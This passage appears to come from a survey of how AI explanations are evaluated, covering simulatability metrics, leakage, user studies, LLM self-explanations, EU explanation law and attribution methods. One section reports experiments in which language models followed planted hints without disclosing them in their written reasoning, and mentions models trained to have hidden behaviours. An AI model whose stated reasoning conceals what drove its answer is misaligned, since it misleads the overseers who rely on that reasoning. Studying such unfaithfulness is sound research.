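The simple medical model originally used 32 broad groups of diagnoses. A more complex model used 264 narrower groups and had an error of 96.52%. With 19 of those narrower groups added, the simple model did slightly better than the complex one. Adding features only loosely fits the rule about hypothesis classes. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this but reply that experts could still read the enlarged model.

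MMD-critic selects *prototypes*, which are examples meant to represent a dataset, and the classifier gives each new digit the label of the nearest prototype. The value of 0.24 compares MMD-critic's prototypes with randomly chosen ones, and would mean that they remove about three-quarters of the errors. For the same set-up, however, the revised 2018 version reports that accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 76.3%, so δ is 0.92 and only about one in twelve errors is removed.

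In defensive distillation, developers train a network on the output probabilities of another network of the same size to make the new network harder to fool with altered images. This made the network slightly less accurate, so δ was above 1, but it also narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered images, with a γ of 0.8.

The engineer used the rule list to trace a problem to certain gas flows, which he then fixed. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. This δ measures an improvement in the factory, but nobody tested whether the engineer could predict anything better than before.

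The paper's table also gives a γ of 0 for the medical features, LIME and the rule list. This is not evidence that they are robust, because nobody tested these three on altered cases. Both gaps are therefore zero, and any γ satisfies the condition.

### Why the values do not form a ranking

LIME's much higher value in the δ column does not show that it is more interpretable than the rule list, because the two values concern different tasks, recipients and kinds of error. LIME's "before" is the error of choosing features at random, which is easy to beat, while the rule list's "before" is the record of a working factory. The starting point alone can change δ a lot. If the factory had begun with 98% of its wafers within specification, the same rise of one percentage point would have halved the failures and given a δ of 0.5.

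Dhurandhar and colleagues claim only that δ ranks procedures for a given recipient and target distribution. That ranking also depends on how error is measured, as their results on a credit dataset from FICO show. They used a complex model to improve two simpler ones, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier. When they counted misclassified borrowers, naive Bayes improved slightly more, with a δ of 0.97 against the tree's 0.98. When they measured how well the scores ranked good borrowers above bad ones, the tree improved more, with a δ of 0.97 against naive Bayes's 0.99.

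δ is quite informative when everything else is fixed. The 2018 paper compared five ways of choosing 200 prototypes for the digit classifier. ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy both raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 85.2%, for a δ of 0.57. P-Lasso lowered it to 70.1%, for a δ of 1.15, and MMD-critic fell between these. K-medoids ranks third with either its published δ of 0.73 or the 0.80 implied by its published accuracy of 79.2%.

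### Correct answers without an explanation

Suppose the lender wants its officers to predict which applicants will repay, and gives them the right answer with each test case. Their error and δ both fall to zero, but the officers have learned nothing about the scoring model. The rule about hypothesis classes doesn't prevent this, because officers who are given the answers still belong to the same class.

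The general definition does not require that there be a model to explain. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure may act as "an oracle conjuring up useful information", so a good training course in credit assessment would qualify. A narrower version requires the information to come from a complex model, which rules out the course. It still allows a procedure to pass on the model's answers and nothing about how the model reaches them.

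One of their experiments shows that δ is only loosely related to understanding. They trained five neural networks of different sizes to read digits, then used each network's confidence to decide how much weight a much simpler network should give each training image. The largest network, with about 1.2 million parameters, was the most accurate, but one with about 50,000 helped the simple network most, giving a δ of 0.95 compared with 0.98 for the largest. The largest network was almost certain about nearly 98% of the images, so its confidence gave little indication of which were hard. The simple network had learned which digits to concentrate on, which is useful information about digits but reveals very little about the network that supplied it.

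A true explanation can also score poorly under the definition. Suppose the lender's model penalises people who have moved house, although they repay as often as anyone else. An officer who learns of the penalty and trusts it may predict repayment worse than before, even though he now predicts the model's decisions better.

### Measuring agreement with the model

One remedy is to compare the recipient with the model instead of with real outcomes. Pan and Zhang (2021) do this in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*. Their definition also uses the letter δ, but for a different quantity. They call system B δ-interpretable by system A on a given input if the two outputs differ by less than δ. If the model scores an applicant at 0.31 and an officer would have given 0.35, the model is δ-interpretable by the officer on that applicant for any δ above 0.04. The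 share of all inputs on which this holds is called *u*. A smaller δ usually means a lower *u*.

This δ is a tolerance, whereas Dhurandhar's is a ratio of errors. If an experienced officer's judgement already matches the model's, the model is highly interpretable by him under Pan and Zhang's definition. But an explanation can hardly improve his predictions of the model, so Dhurandhar's δ will be close to 1, or undefined if he makes no errors at all.

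As with inference equivariance, an officer could pass this test using reasoning unrelated to the model's. Pan and Zhang also gave a stricter version, in which each observed step of B's processing must match a step of A's, in the same order. A may have extra steps, so B can be interpretable by A but not the reverse. This version resembles causal abstraction without the swapping of internal values. Pan and Zhang concede that they cannot check it directly for people, who may recognise a handwritten 4 in many ways and are sometimes unaware of any steps. They instead trained image classifiers layer by layer and asked a user whether each unit corresponded to a meaningful concept.

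It is possible to combine the two approaches by using Dhurandhar's ratio but counting disagreement with the model as the error. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in effect do this with their *normalized simulatability gain*:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Accuracy here is the share of a model's answers that an observer predicts correctly. Since the error is 1 minus the accuracy, the gain equals 1 − δ.

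Researchers asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other models then predicted what that model would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations produced average gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or δ values of 0.89 to about 0.64. However, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

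An explanation that helps its recipient predict a model correctly may not contain information specific to that model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The predictive gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the four other families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent, but the unrelated models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. If the models reason alike, an explanation from one could be partly true of both.

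Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, got a similar result with questions about short passages of text. They gave a language model acting as a judge the reasoning that a Llama model wrote before answering one question. The judge's accuracy in predicting Llama's answer to another question about the same passage rose by 24.0 percentage points. With the same reasoning, its accuracy in predicting other models' answers rose by 18.2 points on average. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

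### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

An explanation can also encode the model's output. For example, a method could highlight the first word of a film review if the model classified the review as positive, and the second word if the model classified it as negative. Anyone who works out the code can predict every classification without knowing what the model responds to.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) deals with leakage by sorting the cases into two groups, according to whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. It measures the explanation's benefit in each group and averages the two results, so that a large number of leaky cases cannot dominate. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) doubted that this is enough. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and the measure is undefined. They pointed out that the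 measure can still give a high score if all but one leak.

Their solution was to withhold explanations during the test. One model, the *teacher*, labels a set of examples, and a *student* model learns to imitate it. One version of the student trains on only the examples and labels, while another also gets the explanations. Both then predict the teacher's labels for new examples without explanations. The value of the explanations is how much more often the version trained with them agrees with the teacher. An explanation that only encodes the label doesn't help, because the student has no explanations to decode during the test.

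Pruthi and colleagues used a teacher that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each method marked the 10% of words it ranked most important, and training encouraged the student to attend to those words. The table shows some results for one student after 2,000 reviews, with agreement converted to δ.

| Words marked | Agreement with the teacher | δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 1.00 |
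| Random words | 92.4% | 1.03 |
| A code for the label | 88.3% | 1.58 |
| LIME's choice | 92.6% | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients' choice | 93.6% | 0.86 |
| The words with most attention | 95.2% | 0.65 |

Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. Attention weights are numbers inside the teacher that control how much it draws on each word. They did well with a student trained to match its own attention to the marked words, a setup that might seem to favor them unfairly. They also did well with a student that had no attention mechanism and learned to predict the marked words as a second task.

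This test also has a loophole, because an explanation that consisted of all the teacher's parameters would let the student copy the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues closed it by allowing only explanations in a form people can read, and by using some students whose design differs from the teacher's. Dhurandhar's rule about hypothesis classes serves a similar purpose.

The ranking of methods depends somewhat on the student. Across all pairs of students and training procedures, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ranking depends even more on the kind of test. LIME did poorly here but came first on two common measures, one that deletes the marked words and one that shows the model only those words. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME fitting its simple model to similarly altered reviews. They also tried the test on 30 people and found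 no significant differences between methods.

Many researchers now use language models in place of human recipients, which makes leaks harder to rule out. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that various text classifiers would assign. Each classifier was right on half of the chosen test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when they were given only the task and the class names. They evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers, and explanations added little.

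Earlier work replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop language models from relying on what they already knew. Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every other explanation of its type because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for. They recommend including such a dummy in any comparison of this kind. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may make better use of real explanations.

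Tests that show an explanation can lead to different conclusions from tests that withhold it. Hong and Roth ran both kinds on the same explanations, and the results agreed best for the models' written reasoning. For feature attributions put into sentences, the two results were only weakly related or even opposite. An attribution may therefore help someone while they can see it without teaching them anything they can use on the next case. For the lender, the right test depends on whether its officers will see an explanation with every application or only during training.

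### Judging explanations by the actions they enable

People usually want to predict what a model will do for some further purpose. Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it changes. They call work *actionable* if its insights about an AI model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They place work on two dimensions, *concreteness* (how precisely it specifies the action) and *validation* (how much evidence there is that the action works).

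Suppose an engineer finds the signal in the lender's network that combines missed payments with a house move. If she says only that this might lead to fairer lending, her work is low on both concreteness and validation. If she writes a detailed plan for removing the signal, her work is concrete but not validated. If she removes the signal and shows that the lender approves more people who go on to repay, without more defaults, her work is high on both.

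Work that starts low on both can still matter later. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Mor Geva and others described certain layers of a language model as a memory that links patterns to outputs. Geva's team recommended no particular action, but other researchers later drew on the study to develop ways of editing what a model has learned.

This example also supports the first objection that Orgad and colleagues discuss. The researcher David Bau defends curiosity-driven work because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree, and answer that they want the field to keep track of actionability without requiring it of every paper. That is reasonable, but it may be hard to maintain. Reviewers who treat actionability as a core criterion will probably judge exploratory papers more harshly, even though the proposal makes room for them.

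Other critics hold that safety should be the only goal, and that using interpretability to improve performance could do harm by making AI more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader framework that includes both safety and performance, but this preference doesn't answer the worry about capabilities.

A third group doubts that actionable interpretability is achievable. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of beating simpler alternatives, but reply that the field is young and already has successes. Researchers used influence functions to remove unhelpful demonstrations from a robot's training data, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Chess grandmasters learned something new from concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. Such cases don't show how often to expect success.

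Actionability and δ both require a particular recipient and purpose, and both depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the information. The chip factory's rule list does well by both standards, since the engineer took a specific action and the yield rose.

The two approaches differ in what the information must be about and what it is compared with. Orgad and colleagues require insights about an AI model, so a course in credit assessment would not count, however much it helped. They also want comparisons with methods from outside interpretability, such as prompting, whereas δ compares the recipient only with its own earlier performance. An explanation with a δ of 0.5 is less impressive if a simple checklist would have achieved 0.3. Orgad and colleagues assess separately whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether its audience can understand it, so the result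 is not a single number.

An explanation can also meet one standard and fail the other. An officer may become much better at predicting the lender's model, which gives a low δ, but go on treating applicants exactly as before. An auditor may learn from one explanation that the model uses a feature the law forbids, which gives her grounds to make the lender withdraw the model even if her predictions of its scores hardly improve.

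## Information: what people learn from explanations and what they are owed

To find out how much an explanation helps loan officers, researchers have to test it with loan officers. They have run many similar experiments with students and members of the public, and have usually found small benefits.

### Two early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) describes four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants used a weighted sum of two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a weighted sum of eight. Within each group, some people saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The versions made the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so differences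 in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. The reported test statistics imply a large advantage over the other groups, about 0.9 standard deviations. People who could see all eight weights did worst, even though they had more information about their model than people who saw no weights.

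Understanding the small model didn't lead people to follow it more closely, although copying it would have made them more accurate on average. Understanding it didn't help them catch its mistakes either. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which repeated the first with lower prices.

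This probably happened because the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared. A lender might get a similar benefit by asking loan officers to record their own view of an application before they see the score.

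*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five explanation methods by testing them on 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before and after seeing explanations, the students predicted each model's answers, either for new cases or for altered versions of the explained cases. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so that students could not do well just by giving the correct answer each time.

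Only two of the 20 reported comparisons were clearly positive, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points from a baseline of about 71% (a δ of about 0.62). A method that explains an answer by pointing to a similar known case raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points from about 63%. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits.

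An explanation can be accurate and still not help. The Anchor method looks for a condition under which a model's answer rarely changes. For a positive review of "a bittersweet film", the condition it found was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied and the students had to guess the model's answer.

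The students' ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. Students rated a combination of four methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve the accuracy of their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's behavior better when they rated an explanation highly.

### Evidence from 2026

Larger and more recent studies have made the estimates more precise, but the benefits of explanations still look small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles about classification decisions. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that benefit came from the predictions, because people who also received explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations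 better than people who received predictions alone. At that difference, a randomly chosen person with predictions and explanations would beat one with only predictions about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even that may be an overestimate. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the benefit was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar examples added 0.07 and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but these differences between types of explanation could be due to chance.

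Haag's analysis measures whether people made correct decisions, not whether they understood the model. These can differ: in the apartment experiments, the people who best understood the small model made no better decisions. The analysis also left out studies in which people received explanations after a task to help them learn for the next one. Averages can also hide the effects of explanations in particular uses. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could delegate each prediction to an AI. Experts who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, which made them delegate more often and more effectively.

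*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn more from a more faithful explanation. Two hundred people saw line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip. A heat map highlighted part of each graph. For one group the highlighting covered that stretch, and for the other three it was off by a set amount. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

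| Overlap between the highlighting and the right stretch | Average accuracy (50% is guessing) | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, as could the difference between the bottom two. Slightly improving an explanation method's faithfulness may therefore not help anyone understand the model better, though a large improvement can. Every group had a heat map, so the experiment doesn't show how much a correct one helps compared with none.

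Even with perfect highlighting, many people stayed near chance. Of the 51 participants in that group, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, but only 12 of those 23 could say that the answers depended on peaks and dips. Nine described a wrong pattern and two found none. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. People's confidence in their understanding was also unreliable. In the two groups with the worst highlighting, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

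A single measure of understanding can therefore mislead. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), an experiment with a model of bicycle demand, separately measures three things: how well people predict, whether they know how the model treats particular features, and whether they can tell where it performs badly. A lender that wants its officers to overrule bad scores should likewise test whether they do, because officers may predict the model's scores well and feel that they understand it without noticing its mistakes.

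### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer when asked. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Both are much easier to read than a list of feature scores, but either may still be unfaithful.

Researchers have often tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Other work it cites found that models often keep writing reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

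*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a strict standard on the model axis. It requires a faithful explanation to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the answer, and divides this requirement into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and cites late payments in its reasoning. If the decision depends on that reasoning, changing the step about late payments should be able to change the decision. If the reasoning is also complete, a reader can use it to predict what the model will do with other applicants.

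Researchers can test that last idea without access to the model's internals. Mayne and colleagues did so with 18 language models by checking whether a model's explanation helped readers predict its answers to altered questions. They prefer this test to planting hints because stronger models may stop being influenced by hints, and the hint test would then not show whether their explanations are faithful.

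One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail. They asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. A reader who believed this would expect the same choice if the men and women changed places, but the model then chose to swerve.

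Explanations that misled every reader were most common among very small models. For the larger proprietary models, the share was mostly between 6% and 9%. In questions about people's incomes, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations mostly came from the models' difficulty in describing how they used the most relevant facts, not from hidden social bias, though the dilemma about the car is an exception.

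The readers in that study were language models, and people seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is so small that it may well be due to chance, though Hong and Roth count it as evidence that explanations help people. The much larger rise in confidence is concerning because accuracy improved so little.

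The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. For instance, an explanation that mentioned a free lunch programme for eligible children helped a participant predict the answer to a related question about school lunches. Explanations were less useful when the altered question changed a condition they did not cover. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess.

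In the same study, language models acting as readers gained about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the reader's strength. The comparison isn't exact, partly because the models could apparently decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. In a different task, three of the language models that Poché and colleagues used as readers agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions. Agreement among several language models is therefore weak evidence about what people will learn.

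*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that a model writes about itself. Many of these tests remove words from the input and compare the answers, which can make the input unnatural. Asking for an explanation can also make the model perform worse, so it may behave slightly differently when it explains an answer than when it only gives one. Mayne and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by taking both questions from real datasets, but they still have to ask for the explanation, so their results are most informative about systems that routinely explain their answers.

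Questions about heart disease or income also have fairly obvious relevant factors. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied stranger behaviour from ordinary conversations. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 out of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the names evidently caused most of the errors. They automated this kind of investigation and collected thousands of cases in which they knew whether a particular edit to the prompt changed the behaviour.

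Karvonen and colleagues then had a second language model predict the effect of each edit, with or without tools that read the first model's internal activity. None of the three tools, which included sparse autoencoders, improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the edited idea and the odd behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, which describes activations in plain English, the output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. All three tools had been useful in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained a model to have a hidden behaviour. The study excluded activation patching and other interventions, so the result isn't evidence against those methods.

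Training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour helped more, and they improved substantially even on kinds of prompts absent from their training. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. It may be easier to teach a language model to say whether a change would matter than to say why it behaved as it did, and knowing whether a change would matter might be enough for a rejected applicant.

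Reading the chain of thought is an unreliable substitute. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their procedure to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from the written reasoning, and some cases where it was unfaithful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Disclosure without understanding

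An organisation can disclose a great deal about a model without helping anyone understand it, as happened with the people who saw all eight weights in the apartment experiment. It can also disclose facts that have little to do with how the model works. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model functions or produced an output, and "transparency" for questions about how people designed, tested and govern the system. A lender could publish its test results and the names of the managers responsible without telling a rejected applicant why it refused her.

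Conversely, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, look for faithful explanations that reveal as little as possible about the model. They have in mind a company whose competitors might submit many invented applications and train a copy of its model on the decisions and explanations. They use "not transparent" to mean that outsiders cannot easily reproduce the model, which differs from Mittelstadt's sense.

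Their method applies to models made of rules. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, and a 20-year-old applicant earns less than that. The lender could tell her that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with incomes below $5,000. This is true, but a competitor who reads it learns nothing about how the model treats older people with low incomes.

Formally, if *r* is the set of conditions in a rule that the applicant meets, an explanation *e* counts as faithful if it contains all of *r*. It may also contain other conditions that are true of her. The method looks for the faithful explanation that

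minimises the number of training examples that fit *e*, with at most *l* conditions in *e*

where the lender chooses the limit *l*. The fewer people the explanation describes, the less a competitor learns from it. Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three strategies for copying a model and found that it protected the model effectively.

The applicant may well misunderstand such an explanation. If she thinks her age counted against her, she might wait until she is 21, apply again with the same income, and be refused for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could have written its rule as two rules, one for people up to 20 and one for older people, without changing any decision. The explanation would then state one of the rules in full. This is logically correct, but people usually take a stated reason to be one that made a difference. Zhong and colleagues would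 attach a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but this doesn't tell her that one of the listed conditions was unnecessary.

The explanation is thus accurate on the model axis, in that it gives conditions sufficient for refusal. It does badly on the information axis if the applicant wants to know what to change. A lender that adopted the method would need to check separately whether applicants could use the explanations.

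### What European law requires

Zhong and colleagues treat faithful explanations as a legal requirement for lenders in both the United States and the European Union. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, which concerned what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

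The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula alone would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. It could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

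This duty falls mainly on the information axis, because the company must give the person something they can understand. It also involves the data axis, since the person must learn how the company used their data. The words "actually applied" add a requirement on the model axis, which rules out a plausible story unrelated to the score. Adding an irrelevant age condition to a rule about income also seems hard to reconcile with these words, especially as it would mislead the applicant about which changes matter.

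The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limitations. These duties belong to the model and information axes. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the input data or the data used for training and testing, which belongs to the data axis. The article does not entitle credit applicants to receive anything directly.

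Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It belongs mainly to the information axis. It covers the whole decision, including anything a loan officer contributed, so a faithful account of the system's score alone might not satisfy it.

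The data protection duty already applies. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 86 were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not list Article 86 for postponement, but it did list the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. Lenders can find the final dates in the current consolidated text of the Act.

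None of these provisions requires a lender to test its explanations on the people who receive them. The experiments suggest that asking applicants whether they understood would not be a good test. A better test, already part of the lender's working definition for rejected applicants, is whether the changes applicants name would win approval.

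## Comparing explanation methods on all three axes

Before a lender can run such a test, it has to choose which explanations to try, and practitioners often have little basis for choosing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen cited ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for picking a method, 16 cited popularity and only 10 cited rigorous research. Eight had not known which method to choose, and 15 had not known how to check an explanation's quality. The 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques between them.

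The research literature gives them limited help. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 22 of 25 spot checks, so these shares are approximate.

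Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have developed explanation methods without first deciding what the methods are for. They argue that deep learning could produce useful methods before anyone had a theory of them because predictive accuracy gave it a clear measure of progress, which explanation methods lack. Comparing explanation methods therefore requires a common way to describe them and a common test.

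### What attribution methods share

Zhang and colleagues describe feature, data and component attribution in the same form. Given a model's output *f*(*x*) for an applicant *x*, a method assigns a score φᵢ(*x*) to each input feature, ψⱼ(*x*) to each training example, or γₖ(*x*) to each internal component. They classify the methods by how each computes its scores, and the table shows part of this classification.

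| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one thing | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients (slopes) | Integrated gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a weighted sum | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

Occlusion covers part of an image with grey squares and measures how the prediction changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. COAR predicts the effect of removing several components by adding up their scores, much as datamodels do for training examples.

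Methods in the same row tend to have the same weaknesses. In all three columns, removing one thing at a time understates the importance of anything that has a substitute, and a weighted sum leaves out the effects of combinations. Someone who knows LIME's problems can therefore anticipate many of the problems with datamodels.

Costs differ much more between columns, because removing a training example means retraining the model instead of just rerunning it.

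Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2022 result by Tessa Han and others that brings eight feature attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, under one formula. Each method looks for the weighted sum *g* that minimises

average over altered inputs of ℓ(*f*, *g*)

where ℓ measures the mismatch between the sum and the model. The methods differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the mismatch. Occlusion removes features one at a time, SHAP weights combinations of features by Shapley's formula, and the simplest gradient method uses changes that shrink towards zero. Two methods can thus disagree about a prediction because they approximate the model over different sets of inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar formulas might cover data and component attribution, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

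Some researchers prefer to keep the three fields separate, partly because each has its own alternatives to compare against. For example, someone who uses data attribution to choose training examples should also consider other ways of selecting a small representative dataset. This is a fair point about research communities, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that the techniques are similar.

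Some later work combines kinds of attribution in one calculation. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, start from the output of the untrained network and break down the change that training made to it:

final output = starting output − Σ (influence of example *k* through parameter *i* at training step *s*) − effect of weight decay

The formula has a term for every combination of example, parameter, training step and output. Adding up the terms for each example gives data attribution, and adding them up for each parameter gives component attribution. The formula gives no scores for input features. With 100 numerical steps per training update, it reproduced every classification by three small networks, but with ten steps it reproduced only 74.8% of the classifications by one of them. A large model would have far too many terms to store.

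*Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead uses influence functions to trace parts of a language model back to training examples. In experiments on Pythia models, removing a small share of highly influential examples significantly hindered the formation of particular attention heads, components that move information between words. Adding more such examples made the heads form faster, and random changes to the data had neither effect.

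These results show that the data and model axes can be studied together. None of them shows what a recipient would learn from the scores, and Zhang and colleagues' scheme does not accommodate counterfactual explanations, which contain no scores.

### Recording where a claim comes from

GFGE covers a wider range of methods. In this framework, Zhong defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations. Data are interpretable to the extent that an observer can attach meaning to the features, their measurement and their constraints. A model is interpretable to the extent that an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question.

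Zhong describes a method by breaking it into operations and giving each operation one of five roles. The entries for LIME and SHAP follow.

| Role | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the data | Put features in a readable form | Record what the features mean and which background population to use |
| Interpret the model | Nothing needed | Nothing needed, except the tree structure in TreeSHAP |
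| Interpret the outputs | The prediction and the outputs for altered inputs | The prediction |
| Run an additional analysis | Alter the input and fit a simple model | Evaluate combinations of features and compute Shapley values |
| Select and present findings | Show the coefficients as important features | Show a ranked list, a bar chart or a sentence |

Zhong also attaches a record to each claim in an explanation, listing the claim's source, the operation that produced it, any earlier claims it depends on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. For example, the Shapley calculation for the lender's neural network produced the claim that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 0.36. The source is the network's outputs for altered applications, and the scope is one applicant. The assumption is that the applicant is compared with someone who has no missed payments and has not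 moved house. One limitation is that the figure combines the effect of missed payments alone with part of the penalty for both missing payments and moving house.

Such records can help distinguish explanations that look the same. A rule that refuses people with incomes below $5,000 might be one the lender's model applies, or it might come from a simpler tree that an analyst fitted to imitate the model. In GFGE, the analyst interprets the model in the first case and runs an additional analysis in the second, where the imitation may be inaccurate. The analyst marks a necessary step as unresolved if the evidence for it is missing.

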